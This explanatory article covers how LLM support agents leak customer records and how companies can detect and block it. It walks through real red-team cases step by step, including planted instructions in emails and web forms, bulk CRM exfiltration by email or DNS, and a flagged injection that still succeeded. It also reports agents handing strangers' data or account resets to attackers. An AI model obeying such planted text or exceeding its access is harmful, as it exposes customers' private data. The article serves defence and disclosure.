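# How customer records leak through LLM support agents, and how bulk extraction can be detected and blocked

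## What is an LLM support agent, and how do customer records pass through it?

An LLM support agent is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language and can look up or change information in the company's systems. It is built around a large language model (LLM), which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The company connects the model to tools, which are ordinary programs that fetch an order, find an account, book a return or send an email. A chatbot can recite the returns policy without tools, but to tell a customer where her parcel is, it has to use one to read her order.

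The agent reads customer records as database entries with named fields. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop for testing support agents, and its records give a simplified but fair picture of real ones. A customer's entry holds a name, home address, email address, payment methods and a list of order numbers. An order's entry holds the delivery address again, every item with its price, a tracking number and the payment history.

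Such agents are now common, though estimates vary widely. *State of Service* (2026), a survey of 3,075 service professionals in 13 countries by Salesforce, which sells these agents, found that 66% of service organisations used agentic AI in spring 2026, up from 39% a year before. Of the companies that had agents, 77% ran them for both staff and customers, which would mean that about half of all service organisations, if not more, have customer-facing agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people across all kinds of business by the consultancy McKinsey, used a stricter measure, which was whether agents had got past the pilot stage in a given function. For service operations, 9% said they had, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the figures. Customers seem lukewarm, and the research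 firm Gartner (2026) found their use of company chatbots statistically unchanged since 2022. Low use does little to protect the data, because an attacker needs only one open chat window, and most support agents in the Salesforce survey could reach at least some sensitive data, though seldom all of it.

### The path of one request

Suppose an online shop has 200,000 customers and 50,000 support sessions a day. That averages about 35 new conversations a minute, round the clock, which is far too many for staff to read each reply before it goes out. The shop's agent has three tools. `get_order(order_id)` returns an order's record, `find_customer(email)` returns the account linked to an email address, and `send_email` sends a message.

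A customer writes that order 48213 has not arrived. The shop's software combines the shop's standing instructions, a description of the three tools, and her message into one text for the model. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request that names `get_order` and gives 48213 as the order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The shop's software takes the number from the request and runs the database query.

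Here, the database returns the whole order record as the tool output. The software then sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages, the tool call and the tool output. The record is now in the model's context, the text from which the model predicts its next words. The model may call another tool, and the loop that Anthropic describes repeats until the model makes no more tool calls. The model then writes a reply saying that the parcel left the depot on Tuesday and should arrive on Thursday, and the software shows it in the chat window.

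The reply needed only a delivery status, but the context also received a name, an address, a shopping list and payment details. Only the model's choice of words kept those details out of the reply. They also remain in the context because each later turn includes the conversation's history, so an address that entered at the second message can still appear at the twelfth.

The customer sees none of this traffic. Benchmarks work the same way. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the simulated user sees the agent's reply but not the tool calls, the tool results or the state of the database. An attacker has the same limit, so to extract a record he needs the agent to put it in an externally visible response, which may be chat text, an email, a link or an image that someone's browser loads.

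The database query also needs a login, whose rights determine which records it can read. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes two options. The agent can run with the rights of the person who started it, or as a dedicated "AI user" with its own rights. An employee has a login the agent can use. A visitor to a public chat window often has none, so the company gives the agent a service account, a login that belongs to the software and can often read every customer's data. The invented shop does this, so `get_order` can retrieve any order, no matter who is typing.

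Something else therefore has to establish who the customer is. The agent in *τ-bench* looks the person up by email address, or by name and postcode, which a neighbour or former partner may well know. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) describes a stronger procedure from Salesforce. The agent emails the customer a code, and if she enters it correctly, the system stores her customer ID in a variable. The company can then make later actions use that ID, so that a booking, for instance, always goes to the verified customer.

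The two designs differ in where they put the rule. Yao and colleagues wrote some rules into code, so a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. But the rule that the agent may help only one customer per conversation appears only in the model's instructions. The tool for returning goods takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method, and has no field for the identity of the person asking. Leaving the rule to the model is reasonable in a benchmark that tests whether models follow rules, but it is a poor choice for a shop.

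### Three places to stop a record

The shop can halt a record at three places along this path.

| Place | What the check has to go on | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fetch | The tool call, its arguments and the verified customer | Refuse `get_order` for an order that belongs to someone else |
| When the tool output arrives | The record itself, and how many others the session has already drawn | Hold back a result that contains forty customers' details |
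| When the reply leaves | The finished text and its recipient | Remove an address that is not the reader's own |

Commercial toolkits have hooks at the same places. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how developers can check a tool call's arguments, check its results, and validate or redact the final output before it leaves the system. Blocking a record before it enters the context depends least on the model, because the model cannot leak a record it never received, however cleverly the request is worded. Later checks have more information, because a check on the arguments may see only an order number, which does not show what the record contains or where the model will try to send it.

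In OpenAI's toolkit, the output check runs only on the last agent in the workflow, once it has produced its answer. `send_email` is a tool call, so the email is sent before there is a final answer to check. A shop that checks only chat replies would miss customer records sent by email, so it also needs to check outgoing data at the email tool.

### Two attackers

The person in the chat types to the agent and reads its replies. She may be a genuine customer, with her own account and a correctly entered code, who wants somebody else's record. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents that have privileged tools against this kind of caller, who tries to get the agent to do something unsafe. Sometimes the agent succeeds by refusing. The attacker gets an answer within seconds and can rephrase and try again. She may not even need to trick the agent, because if the system returns an order to anyone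 who supplies its number, a flaw security engineers call broken object-level authorisation, she can get another customer's order by asking for it by number.

The outsider doesn't use the chat, but leaves text where the agent will read it later, such as in an email to the support address, a web form, a note on an order or an attached file. TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) reported one such attack, PipeLeak, on Salesforce's agents. The agent's reply goes to someone else, so the outsider has to make the agent send the records somewhere he can read them. In the shop, he would use `send_email` for this. One advantage he has over the person in the chat is that the agent may read his text in a session with no verified customer. If an employee asks the agent to sort the overnight mail, for example, a rule that compares each record's owner with the session's customer can't work because there is no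 customer to compare.

Both can use prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types it in the chat, and indirect if the agent reads it in an email, form or file. Simon Willison, who coined the term, uses it more narrowly in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), to mean the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He prefers "jailbreaking" for attacks that directly trick a model into embarrassing behaviour. The wider sense is now common, and direct attacks can also expose a company's customer records.

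### Why the model follows the wrong instructions

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's input separately so that the database cannot mistake one for the other. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent. A model receives one run of text and predicts how it continues, so the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the database record all arrive in the same form. The model can therefore follow a sentence in an order note that reads like an instruction.

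Developers mark which text comes from the company, which from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give each source different weight. This helps, up to a point. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) proposes that attacks work because models misjudge which role a passage comes from, and reports that the degree of confusion predicts whether an attack will succeed. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which human testers, and automated attacks that adapt to the defence, came close to a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. Better training may reduce this weakness, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate it.

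The harm a fooled program can do depends on its permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let users run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the output file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that holds authority from two sources, here the user and the company, and has no way to keep them separate.

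A support agent with a service account is in the same position as the compiler. The customer makes the request, but the lookup succeeds because the account has permission to read 200,000 people's data. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program but, in his view, not in a model. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

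Hardy proposed capabilities rather than a cleverer compiler. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so a user who lacks the right has no reference to pass to the compiler. An order number identifies a record but doesn't carry the right to read it. If the shop's software limits every lookup to records the customer may read, a confused model that requests a stranger's order will get nothing back.

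David C passes on a rule of thumb to the same effect, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. An agent chatting with a customer could read that customer's records, but it could read nobody's records while an unknown person's email was in its context. That email may be a genuine complaint about a missing parcel, and something outside the model would have to confirm the sender before the agent could look up the order.

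### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an agent that obeys the wrong person can also leak data. An agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison advises avoiding the combination altogether. His advice is mainly for people who build their own assistants from other companies' tools, and they can often leave out one of the three.

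A support agent needs all three to do its job. It reads orders to answer customers' questions, the customers' messages are untrusted content, and its replies can carry data out. Taking `send_email` away from the agent therefore hampers an outsider, but the person in the chat can still extract records through the replies. The shop could instead remove the agent's access to private data and limit it to what Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* calls public actions, which need no login, such as answering questions about company policies or products. Such an agent has no customer records to leak, but it cannot tell customers where their parcels are. A shop that wants order lookups has to keep all three parts and restrict them by giving the agent access to fewer records and controlling where those records can go.

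## How can someone in the chat obtain other customers' records just by asking?

Suppose a customer of the invented shop has order number 48213 but asks the agent about order 48212. The shop's service account can read every order, so the lookup succeeds, and the agent can tell her what a stranger bought and where he lives. She can get this information without lying or planting a hidden instruction.

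### A lookup with no check on the owner

The shop's flaw is broken object-level authorisation, which web developers knew about long before language models, often as "insecure direct object reference" (IDOR). On a website, an attacker typically exploits it by changing a number in the page's address or in the underlying request, according to *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint warning from the Australian and US cybersecurity agencies ACSC, CISA and NSA. The agencies consider the flaw hard to fix from outside the application, because each application has its own rules about who may see what and no standard library can supply them. Attackers can also automate the requests. In 2012, an attacker took the personal data of more than 100,000 mobile device owners from a US communications company's public website.

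The flaw is still common. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put it first in its 2023 list of API risks. APIs are the interfaces through which programs request data from each other. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* explains that servers often don't fully track who is making a request, and rely on the identifiers that the requester sends.

An internal interface can have this flaw for years without much harm. Suppose the shop wrote `get_order` a decade ago for its call centre. Staff needed to open any customer's order, so the programmers had no reason to check whose it was. The shop relied on employees to ask callers a few questions first and not to browse. Once the shop connects the same function to a support agent, anyone with a web browser can supply an order number, and the model, rather than an employee, has to decide whether to reveal the address.

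Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three popular packages that connect models to tools: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the particular values in a tool call are allowed. They can require an order number to be a whole number, but that doesn't help, because 48212 and 48213 are both whole numbers. Mellafe Zuvic focuses mainly on tools that move money or change data, and treats the gap as a documented design choice that leaves the check to the developer. In LangChain and LlamaIndex, though, an order lookup goes through the same code as a payment, so lookups also go unchecked unless the shop adds its own check.

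Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the consequence in 2025. It built two versions of an investment assistant, each on a different open-source framework, and attacked both in nine ways. In one attack, the user gave the ID of someone else's transaction, and the assistant fetched it. Unit 42 considers this kind of attack hard to detect because the ID looks like any other. A SQL injection attack on the same assistant, by contrast, contained database code that a filter might recognise. Unit 42's recommendations for the other eight attacks included stricter prompts and content filters, but for this one it recommended only testing the tool for vulnerabilities, which makes sense because the fault is in the tool.

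### Three reservations from a one-record tool

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes a test closer to customer service. Tenable's researchers made an AI travel agent with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents without writing code. The agent could book trips, send summaries and change reservations. The researchers filled its data store with invented customers and card numbers, and gave it restrictive instructions. They also chose the "get item" action over "get items", so that a customer could see only one reservation at a time.

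The agent at first refused to list its tools, and the researchers needed a variant of a known prompt injection to get the list. They got customer records more easily, by asking in plain words for reservations 23 to 25. The agent ran "get item" several times and returned the card details for all three in one message. By Tenable's own account, this request involved no trick, although the post's headline attributes the card leak to prompt injection.

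The agent could retrieve several records because it works in a loop and can call a tool repeatedly. When a customer asks for three reservations and the tool fetches one at a time, the agent naturally calls it three times. Tenable had limited each call to one record, but nothing limited the number of calls.

A limit of one reservation per conversation would have slowed the attacker down but still exposed another customer's record, because reservation 23 belonged to somebody else. An owner check in the lookup itself would have stopped her at the first record, while still letting an honest customer ask about all three of their own trips.

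Tenable built this agent itself and sells a product for securing such systems. Its test shows that a sensible-looking design can fail, but not how many companies have deployed similar agents. Tenable's next finding concerned a chatbot already running on real shops' websites.

### When an email address is enough

Yuma AI sells support agents to online shops. The company says its software reads live order and customer data from Shopify, a platform many shops run on, and that a shop can add the chat to its pages with three lines of code. Tenable (2026) found that anyone could open the chatbot without logging in, give either a customer's email address or an order number, and receive that customer's purchases and shipping address. Several shops used the chatbot, so a single flaw at Yuma AI put all their customers at risk.

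Tenable rates the flaw as high severity. It has no CVE number, the identifier used in the public catalogue of software flaws, so a shop that watches only that catalogue could miss it. Tenable's advisory lists "No known solution". Yuma AI does not appear to have published a reply or a fix, and it is unclear whether the flaw is still open. Tenable reports no case of anyone misusing it.

An email address is weak proof of identity, and an attacker doesn't need bulk data to do harm. For example, he needs only one lookup to find someone who has moved away from him.

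Support chats exposed customers' records before companies put language models behind them. Vulners, an index of vulnerability reports, lists three about the Shopify Chat application from August to October 2020. The application looked up an order from an email address and an order number, and returned a link to the order's status page. One researcher varied the two entries and found a way to enumerate customers' orders. Another selected a request for an order update and obtained a customer's first and last name from an email address alone. The remaining report described how the chat disclosed order details to an unauthorised user.

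A language model makes the same flaw easier to exploit. The attacker can ask for a range of records in one sentence, as Tenable did, without writing a script, and can also argue for access. In one case from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for testing agents by attacking them, a user falsely claimed that another system had already confirmed the necessary identity and authority. The support agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, looked up the customer by ID and handed over the full name, email address, phone number and postal address. The tool would have supplied the record whatever the user said, so the model's judgement was the customer's only protection.

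### How many guesses it takes

An attacker who has no identifiers has to guess them, which is harder when a smaller share of the possible numbers belongs to real records. If *N* orders are scattered at random among *S* possible numbers, a guess succeeds with probability *N/S*, so a hit takes about *S/N* guesses. Spree, an open-source shop program, uses order numbers with nine random digits by default. GitHub Security Lab (2026) calculated that collecting every Spree order would take up to a billion requests, or about 115 days at 100 requests a second.

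Spree checked ownership by comparing the order's account with the requester's, but it approved everyone if the order had no account. Guest orders have none, so anyone with the order number could open a guest's order and read the name, address and phone number. GitHub Security Lab reported the flaw on 26 January 2026, and Spree's developers published fixes on 5 February.

We can compare numbering schemes using the invented shop, assuming that it has 200,000 orders, one for each customer, and that its agent returns an order to anyone who gives the number. A program that contacts the database interface directly might manage 100 lookups a second. A chat is slower because the model has to process each request, so the last column assumes one lookup every five seconds.

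| Order numbers | Average guesses per hit | Guesses to cover all numbers | Time at 100 a second | Time in one chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive | 1 | 200,000 | 33 minutes | 12 days |
| Seven random digits | 50 | 10 million | 28 hours | 19 months |
| Nine random digits | 5,000 | 1 billion | 115 days | 158 years |

If order numbers are consecutive, nearly every guess returns a record, and the attacker can start from her own order number. The chat's slowness offers little protection unless the shop counts repeated calls and steps in. With 100 chats open at once, the 12 days shrink to less than three hours, and she may also be able to put several numbers in each message.

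Random order numbers protect the database as a whole much better than they protect individual customers. Trying every nine-digit number through one chat would take longer than a human lifetime, but an attacker would find a first stranger's order after about seven hours on average. At 100 requests a second, finding that first order would take under a minute.

The shop can make guessing harder by asking for two facts that must match. Resecurity's *Vulnerabilities in E-Commerce Solutions* describes an order-tracking page that required an email address and an order number with a fixed prefix and seven digits. The attacker knew the email address but still had to find the matching order number. At the shop, a random seven-digit guess would find somebody's order one time in 50. If the shop also required the email address, and each customer had one order, a guess would succeed one time in 10 million.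 At 100 guesses a second, an attacker would still need only about 14 hours on average, so the second fact is of limited use unless the shop also caps attempts.

Longer identifiers make guessing impractical. The agencies' 2023 advisory recommends replacing guessable identifiers with long random ones, but it adds that developers should not use them as a security mechanism in their own right. One reason is that identifiers leak. Customers forward order confirmations and post screenshots of them, and people who think an order number is harmless won't guard it like a password. GitHub Security Lab made the same point about Spree, where an attacker with a leaked order number could access the order directly.

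A leaked list of email addresses has a similar effect on any chatbot that accepts an email address alone. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed*, reported that a Singapore food retailer had exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses because of a bad AI prompt. The error affected marketing emails sent in batches of 1,000 and didn't involve a support agent. An email address alone reveals fairly little, but if a shop whose list had leaked like this also had a chatbot with Yuma's flaw, an attacker could use almost every email address to get the customer's home address and purchases. At the same speed as before, one chat would get through 95,000 email addresses in five and a half days, and a program making 100 requests a second would need 16 minutes.

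A list from an unrelated breach would work less well, since most people on it may never have used the shop. Failed lookups can still be informative, because if the agent replies that it has no account under an address, the attacker learns that this person is not a customer, which matters more at a clinic than at a lamp shop. The billing agent in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, has a tool that reports only whether the caller's details match and locks after three failures. The tool also ties later lookups to the verified account rather than to an identifier supplied by the model.

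### Chatbot breaches in which the model played no part

The best-known chatbot exposure involved the same missing check, but the attackers got in without using the chatbot. McDonald's franchisees recruit staff through McHire, where applicants talk to a bot called Olivia. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025), the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry explain that they first tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed because the bot seemed to have only preset replies. They then found a login page for staff of Paradox.ai, the company behind McHire, and got in with "123456" as both username and password.

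That login gave Carroll and Curry control of a test restaurant. When they opened their own test application, they noticed that the page requested it from an internal interface by its number, which was about 64,185,000. They lowered the number by one and saw another applicant's contact details. The interface also returned a token for logging in as that applicant. By their account, the login stopped working within two hours of their report, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had resolved the problems.

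The widely reported figure of 64 million is the number of applications that were accessible. McDonald's said the researchers had viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM. McHire is poor evidence that people can talk a chatbot into giving up records, but it does show that the interface behind a chatbot can expose them. If Paradox.ai had connected a more flexible agent to that interface as a tool, an applicant could perhaps have read other people's applications from the chat, without finding the staff login.

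Jeremiah Fowler discovered that Sears Home Services, an American repair business, had left three databases open to anyone with a web browser. He describes them in *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* as holding about 3.7 million chat transcripts, call recordings and transcriptions, with no password or encryption. His original report, published by ExpressVPN, dates the files to between 2024 and 2026 and mentions one file with 54,359 complete chat logs. The owner closed the databases the day after Fowler reported them. Checks on an agent's lookups would not have helped, because the transcripts were a second copy of customers' names and addresses that an attacker could read without asking the agent anything.

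SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security firm Pen Test Partners bypassed the safety guardrails on the train operator Eurostar's chatbot, extracted internal system information and inserted web code into the chatbot's replies. The firm obtained no customer records, and Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data was protected by a login. Pen Test Partners warned that the same weaknesses could become more serious if Eurostar later let the chatbot handle bookings or accounts.

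## How can a message planted by an outsider make the agent export records?

An outsider who emails the company or fills in a web form has a harder task than a customer in the chat, because he may not know when the agent will read his message and sees its replies only if it sends them to him. But if the attack works, one message can yield dozens of records, because he can have the agent run a search and send him the results.

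### The stages of an attack

Suppose the invented shop lets its agent answer overnight email by itself, and an outsider wants the customer list. He first finds out what the agent can reach, perhaps by emailing it a few questions about its tools. The model has to write a tool call that the shop's software will accept, and it is more likely to do so if his message names the right tool or file. On a widely used platform he may not need to ask, since the vendor's public documentation often describes the standard tools and record types.

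The attacker then plants his instructions where the agent will read them. An agent that handles an inbox automatically may act on an email within seconds. A comment submitted through a web form is stored like any other and may sit in the database for days, until an employee asks the agent to go through the new entries. The comment does no harm until the software copies it into the model's context.

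When the agent follows the instructions, it queries the database with whatever rights it has. How much it can collect depends largely on the tool. `get_order` takes one order number at a time, so the outsider has to supply numbers or make the agent work through a range of them. Companies often keep customers' details in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, and an agent's CRM tool may return every record that matches a condition, such as all contacts in one country. Long random identifiers don't protect against such a search, because the outsider doesn't need to know any of them.

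Finally, the agent has to send the records out. It can email them, or put them in the address of a link or image so that the outsider's server receives them when a browser requests that address. An email can hold more text than an address, and sending one looks like ordinary work for a support agent.

### A support inbox that anyone could write to

By February 2025, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, had gone through all these stages. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the target, a simplified copy of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. Microsoft had shown McKinsey's agent on its YouTube channel as a flagship example of the product. The agent forwarded each customer's request to the right member of staff and looked up any missing details. McKinsey's version drew on several customer databases, while Zenity's used a Salesforce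 test account. Both agents started work on any email that reached the inbox, whoever had sent it.

*A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how researchers did reconnaissance by emailing the agent and getting it to disclose the names of its data sources and all its tools. Judging by its title, one source was a file recording which employee handled each customer account.

The researchers then emailed the agent telling it to send them that file, and the whole file reached their inbox a few seconds later. It held only about ten rows because the replica was slimmed down, but Zenity says the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. In another email, they told the agent to fetch records with its Salesforce tool and send them to the attacker's address. The agent sent back dozens of full customer records in one message. Nobody at the company that received the emails had to click anything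 or approve the reply.

Zenity set out to take the entire CRM, but a single email held only as many records as would fit, far fewer than a large CRM contains. This limit probably exists because the model has to write out each record itself, and its replies have a maximum length.

If the invented shop's agent had a search tool like the replica's, that ceiling would mean sending 2,000 emails to extract 200,000 customers at 100 short rows per email, or 5,000 emails at 40 full records each. At ten seconds per email, this would take between about five and a half and fourteen hours. The attacker would also have to make the agent fetch a new batch each time, and thousands of long emails to a stranger should attract attention if anyone is counting them. Zenity doesn't report trying this.

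Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft acknowledged the report a week later, confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April, which Zenity tested the next day. On 28 April Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 bounty. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many are overhyped, but calls this one sobering reading. Microsoft's confirmation and payment are better evidence that the attack worked than Zenity's own rather excited account.

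Microsoft did not explain its fix. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that judges whether incoming text looks like prompt injection and keeps suspicious text away from the agent. The emails that had worked in February no longer worked. Zenity thinks this is not enough, because an attacker can vary the wording, tone or language of the same instruction in countless ways, or hide it in a message about something harmless. It compares the fix to adding one malware sample to a blocklist, which does not solve the problem of malware in general.

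A simpler fault in the design was that it also didn't restrict which addresses could start the agent. Zenity advises companies to specify these addresses for an agent that listens to an inbox. That would suit an agent that takes requests from a few business partners, but most of a shop's customers are strangers, so its support agent has to accept email from unfamiliar addresses.

### Web forms as the way in

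Capsule Security, a start-up that sells monitoring for agents, found another flaw in Copilot Studio on 24 November 2025, seven months after Microsoft's fix for Zenity's attack. It named the flaw ShareLeak. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), the attacker used the comment field of a public form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists, to submit text that imitated a system message. In Capsule's test, Copilot Studio added the comment to the agent's instructions without cleaning it first. The agent then read customer data from the connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook.

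Two safeguards failed to stop this. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. The company's data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information on its way out, did not react because the system treated the Outlook email as an authorised action. Zenity had described how a classifier can miss a reworded injection, but this attack showed that an injection can succeed even when the classifier recognises it.

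Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official catalogue entry, followed on 22 January under the number CVE-2026-21520. Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to give a CVE number to a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. The leak described in VentureBeat's article took place in Capsule's test, and the article gives no example of data leaving a patched system. It therefore doesn't support Claw Times's report that the patch had not fully held, or the impression its own headline can give that data went on leaking after the patch.

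Capsule published ShareLeak in April 2026 together with PipeLeak, its attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. PipeLeak began with a public lead form, where potential customers leave their details. The attacker, who needed no login, submitted a form containing instructions and waited for an employee to ask the agent to process the new lead. In Capsule's demonstration, the agent then retrieved lead records in bulk and emailed them out, and the employee saw no sign that anything had left the company.

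Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that "we did not get to any limitation" on volume in the test, and that the agent would have gone on leaking the whole CRM. VentureBeat doesn't give the number of records in the test, so the remark is hard to compare with Zenity's figures, which cover how much fitted into one email. Both could be true of the same system if the agent sends one full email after another. Capsule had an interest in a striking result, since it announced $7 million in funding on the day it published its findings.

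Salesforce had not issued a CVE number or public advisory for PipeLeak when VentureBeat's article appeared. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents' emails would need human approval by default.

Zenity returned to Agentforce in 2026 with an attack it called SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that it also began with a public lead form and waited for the agent to process the entry routinely. The agent looked up account data, including company names and deal sizes, and leaked it through the domain name system (DNS) rather than by email. Computers use DNS to find the server behind a web address. If the agent's output includes an address with the data built into its name, the lookup can carry that data to an attacker who runs the domain's DNS server.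 Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

For its demonstration, Zenity chose to ask for company names and deal sizes, which are less personal than home addresses. Its researchers wrote that they could have asked for anything the agent's record-search tool could reach, which in a typical set-up includes contacts.

PipeLeak and SalesBleed targeted agents that process sales leads rather than support requests, but an attack on the shop's support agent would work in much the same way. A complaint form also puts a stranger's text into the company's database, and an employee may well ask the agent to summarise the day's complaints. If the agent can search all customer records while it does so, instructions planted in a complaint could work the same way as those in a lead.

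### Fixes that close one route at a time

Three research teams found ways to get data out of Salesforce's Agentforce within about a year. Noma Labs disclosed an attack called ForcedLeak in September 2025, and Salesforce responded by restricting links to trusted addresses. PipeLeak got around this by using email, and SalesBleed then bypassed the link restriction itself with DNS. Salesforce's fix for each attack dealt mainly with the channel that attack had used to send data out, and the agent was still prone to following instructions in a record.

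Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells products for managing agent aijacking, is even more pessimistic than David C about fixing it. "Agent aijacking is not a vulnerability you can fix," he said in CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, and companies will have to manage it instead.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistants, explains why vendors concentrate on the routes by which data can leave. An assistant that reads a person's email and shared documents has private data and untrusted content in its context by default. These are two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and the vendor can realistically control only the third, the assistant's connection to the outside.

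Attacks split across several messages are also hard for filters to catch. VentureBeat reports that Capsule documented cases in which the attacker spread instructions over several harmless-looking messages. A filter that checks each message separately misses the attack, because it is only apparent from the sequence. This method seems better suited to someone in the chat than to someone who submits a single form, but an outsider who can send several emails on the same support ticket could also try it.

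Planted emails still worked at the end of 2026 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for employees rather than customers. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December by the security company Cato Networks, describes three ways to make Copilot leak data without a click from the victim. Microsoft had patched an earlier email attack on Copilot, EchoLeak, in June 2025, so it had known about this kind of attack for well over a year.

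### Demonstrations and real thefts

Researchers carried out all the planted-message attacks described above. PromptRiskDB's catalogue entry *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* breaks Zenity's attack into 14 steps and labels it an exercise, and CX Today notes that no real records leaked. Capsule's attacks were also proofs of concept. These demonstrations are more worrying than tests on purpose-built software because the flaws were in products that companies were using, but we can't tell from them how many customers have lost data this way.

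Some secondary reports blur the difference between exposure and actual theft. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers Capsule's findings. A reader who saw only the title could easily think that criminals had already stolen data from Microsoft's and Salesforce's customers. In August 2025, CX Today passed on Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained open to similar injections. That figure is likewise an estimate of exposure, not a count of thefts.

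STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reports that Microsoft listed the ShareLeak flaw as not exploited, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It also gives an automated forecast of a 1.4% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days.

A finding of "not exploited" is somewhat weak evidence that no attack occurred, because a successful attack can be hard to notice. The employee in the PipeLeak test saw nothing unusual, and the Outlook email in the ShareLeak test passed as authorised. A company would probably have to search its logs to find the theft, and it would need a reason to look. VentureBeat advised companies whose agents respond to SharePoint forms to search their logs for the period from 24 November 2025 to 15 January 2026, between Capsule's discovery and the patch.

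Criminals may also have had easier options. CX Today notes that thieves had already stolen real Salesforce data by conventional means, without planting instructions for an agent. In 2026, attackers abused a live support agent on a large scale just by talking to it.

That agent belonged to Meta, which used it to help Instagram users recover their accounts. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers say they asked the chatbot to change the email address on someone else's account. Their claims coincided with takeovers of several prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Muncaster's *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the system had failed to verify email addresses during password resets. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) puts the number of potentially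 compromised accounts at 20,225.

Reports differ on how long this went on. Tech Times says the system skipped the check for six weeks, which would mean about 480 accounts a day. In *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Whittaker (2026), who saw the company's breach notice, describes months of abuse. The flaw affected accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

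The case is strong evidence that criminals will attack support agents if they can profit, but it offers little evidence about planted messages. The attackers typed their requests into the chat themselves, and they took over accounts rather than having the agent export records. Willison (2026) thought it hardly counted as prompt injection, because Meta had given its chatbot the power to take a stranger through the whole recovery process. The fault resembles the missing owner check in an order lookup, except that this tool changed an account instead of reading one. If the reset tool had sent links only to an address already on the account, the chatbot could not have sent one to the attacker, even if persuaded to try.

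## How often do models disclose records they were told to protect?

When a lookup tool doesn't check who owns a record, whether a user sees another customer's data depends on the model. Researchers have tested how well models protect such records, mostly in simulated companies with invented customers. Reported disclosure rates range from well under 1% to above 90%, largely because the tests differ in what the attacker may do and what counts as a successful attack.

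### Passwords and home addresses

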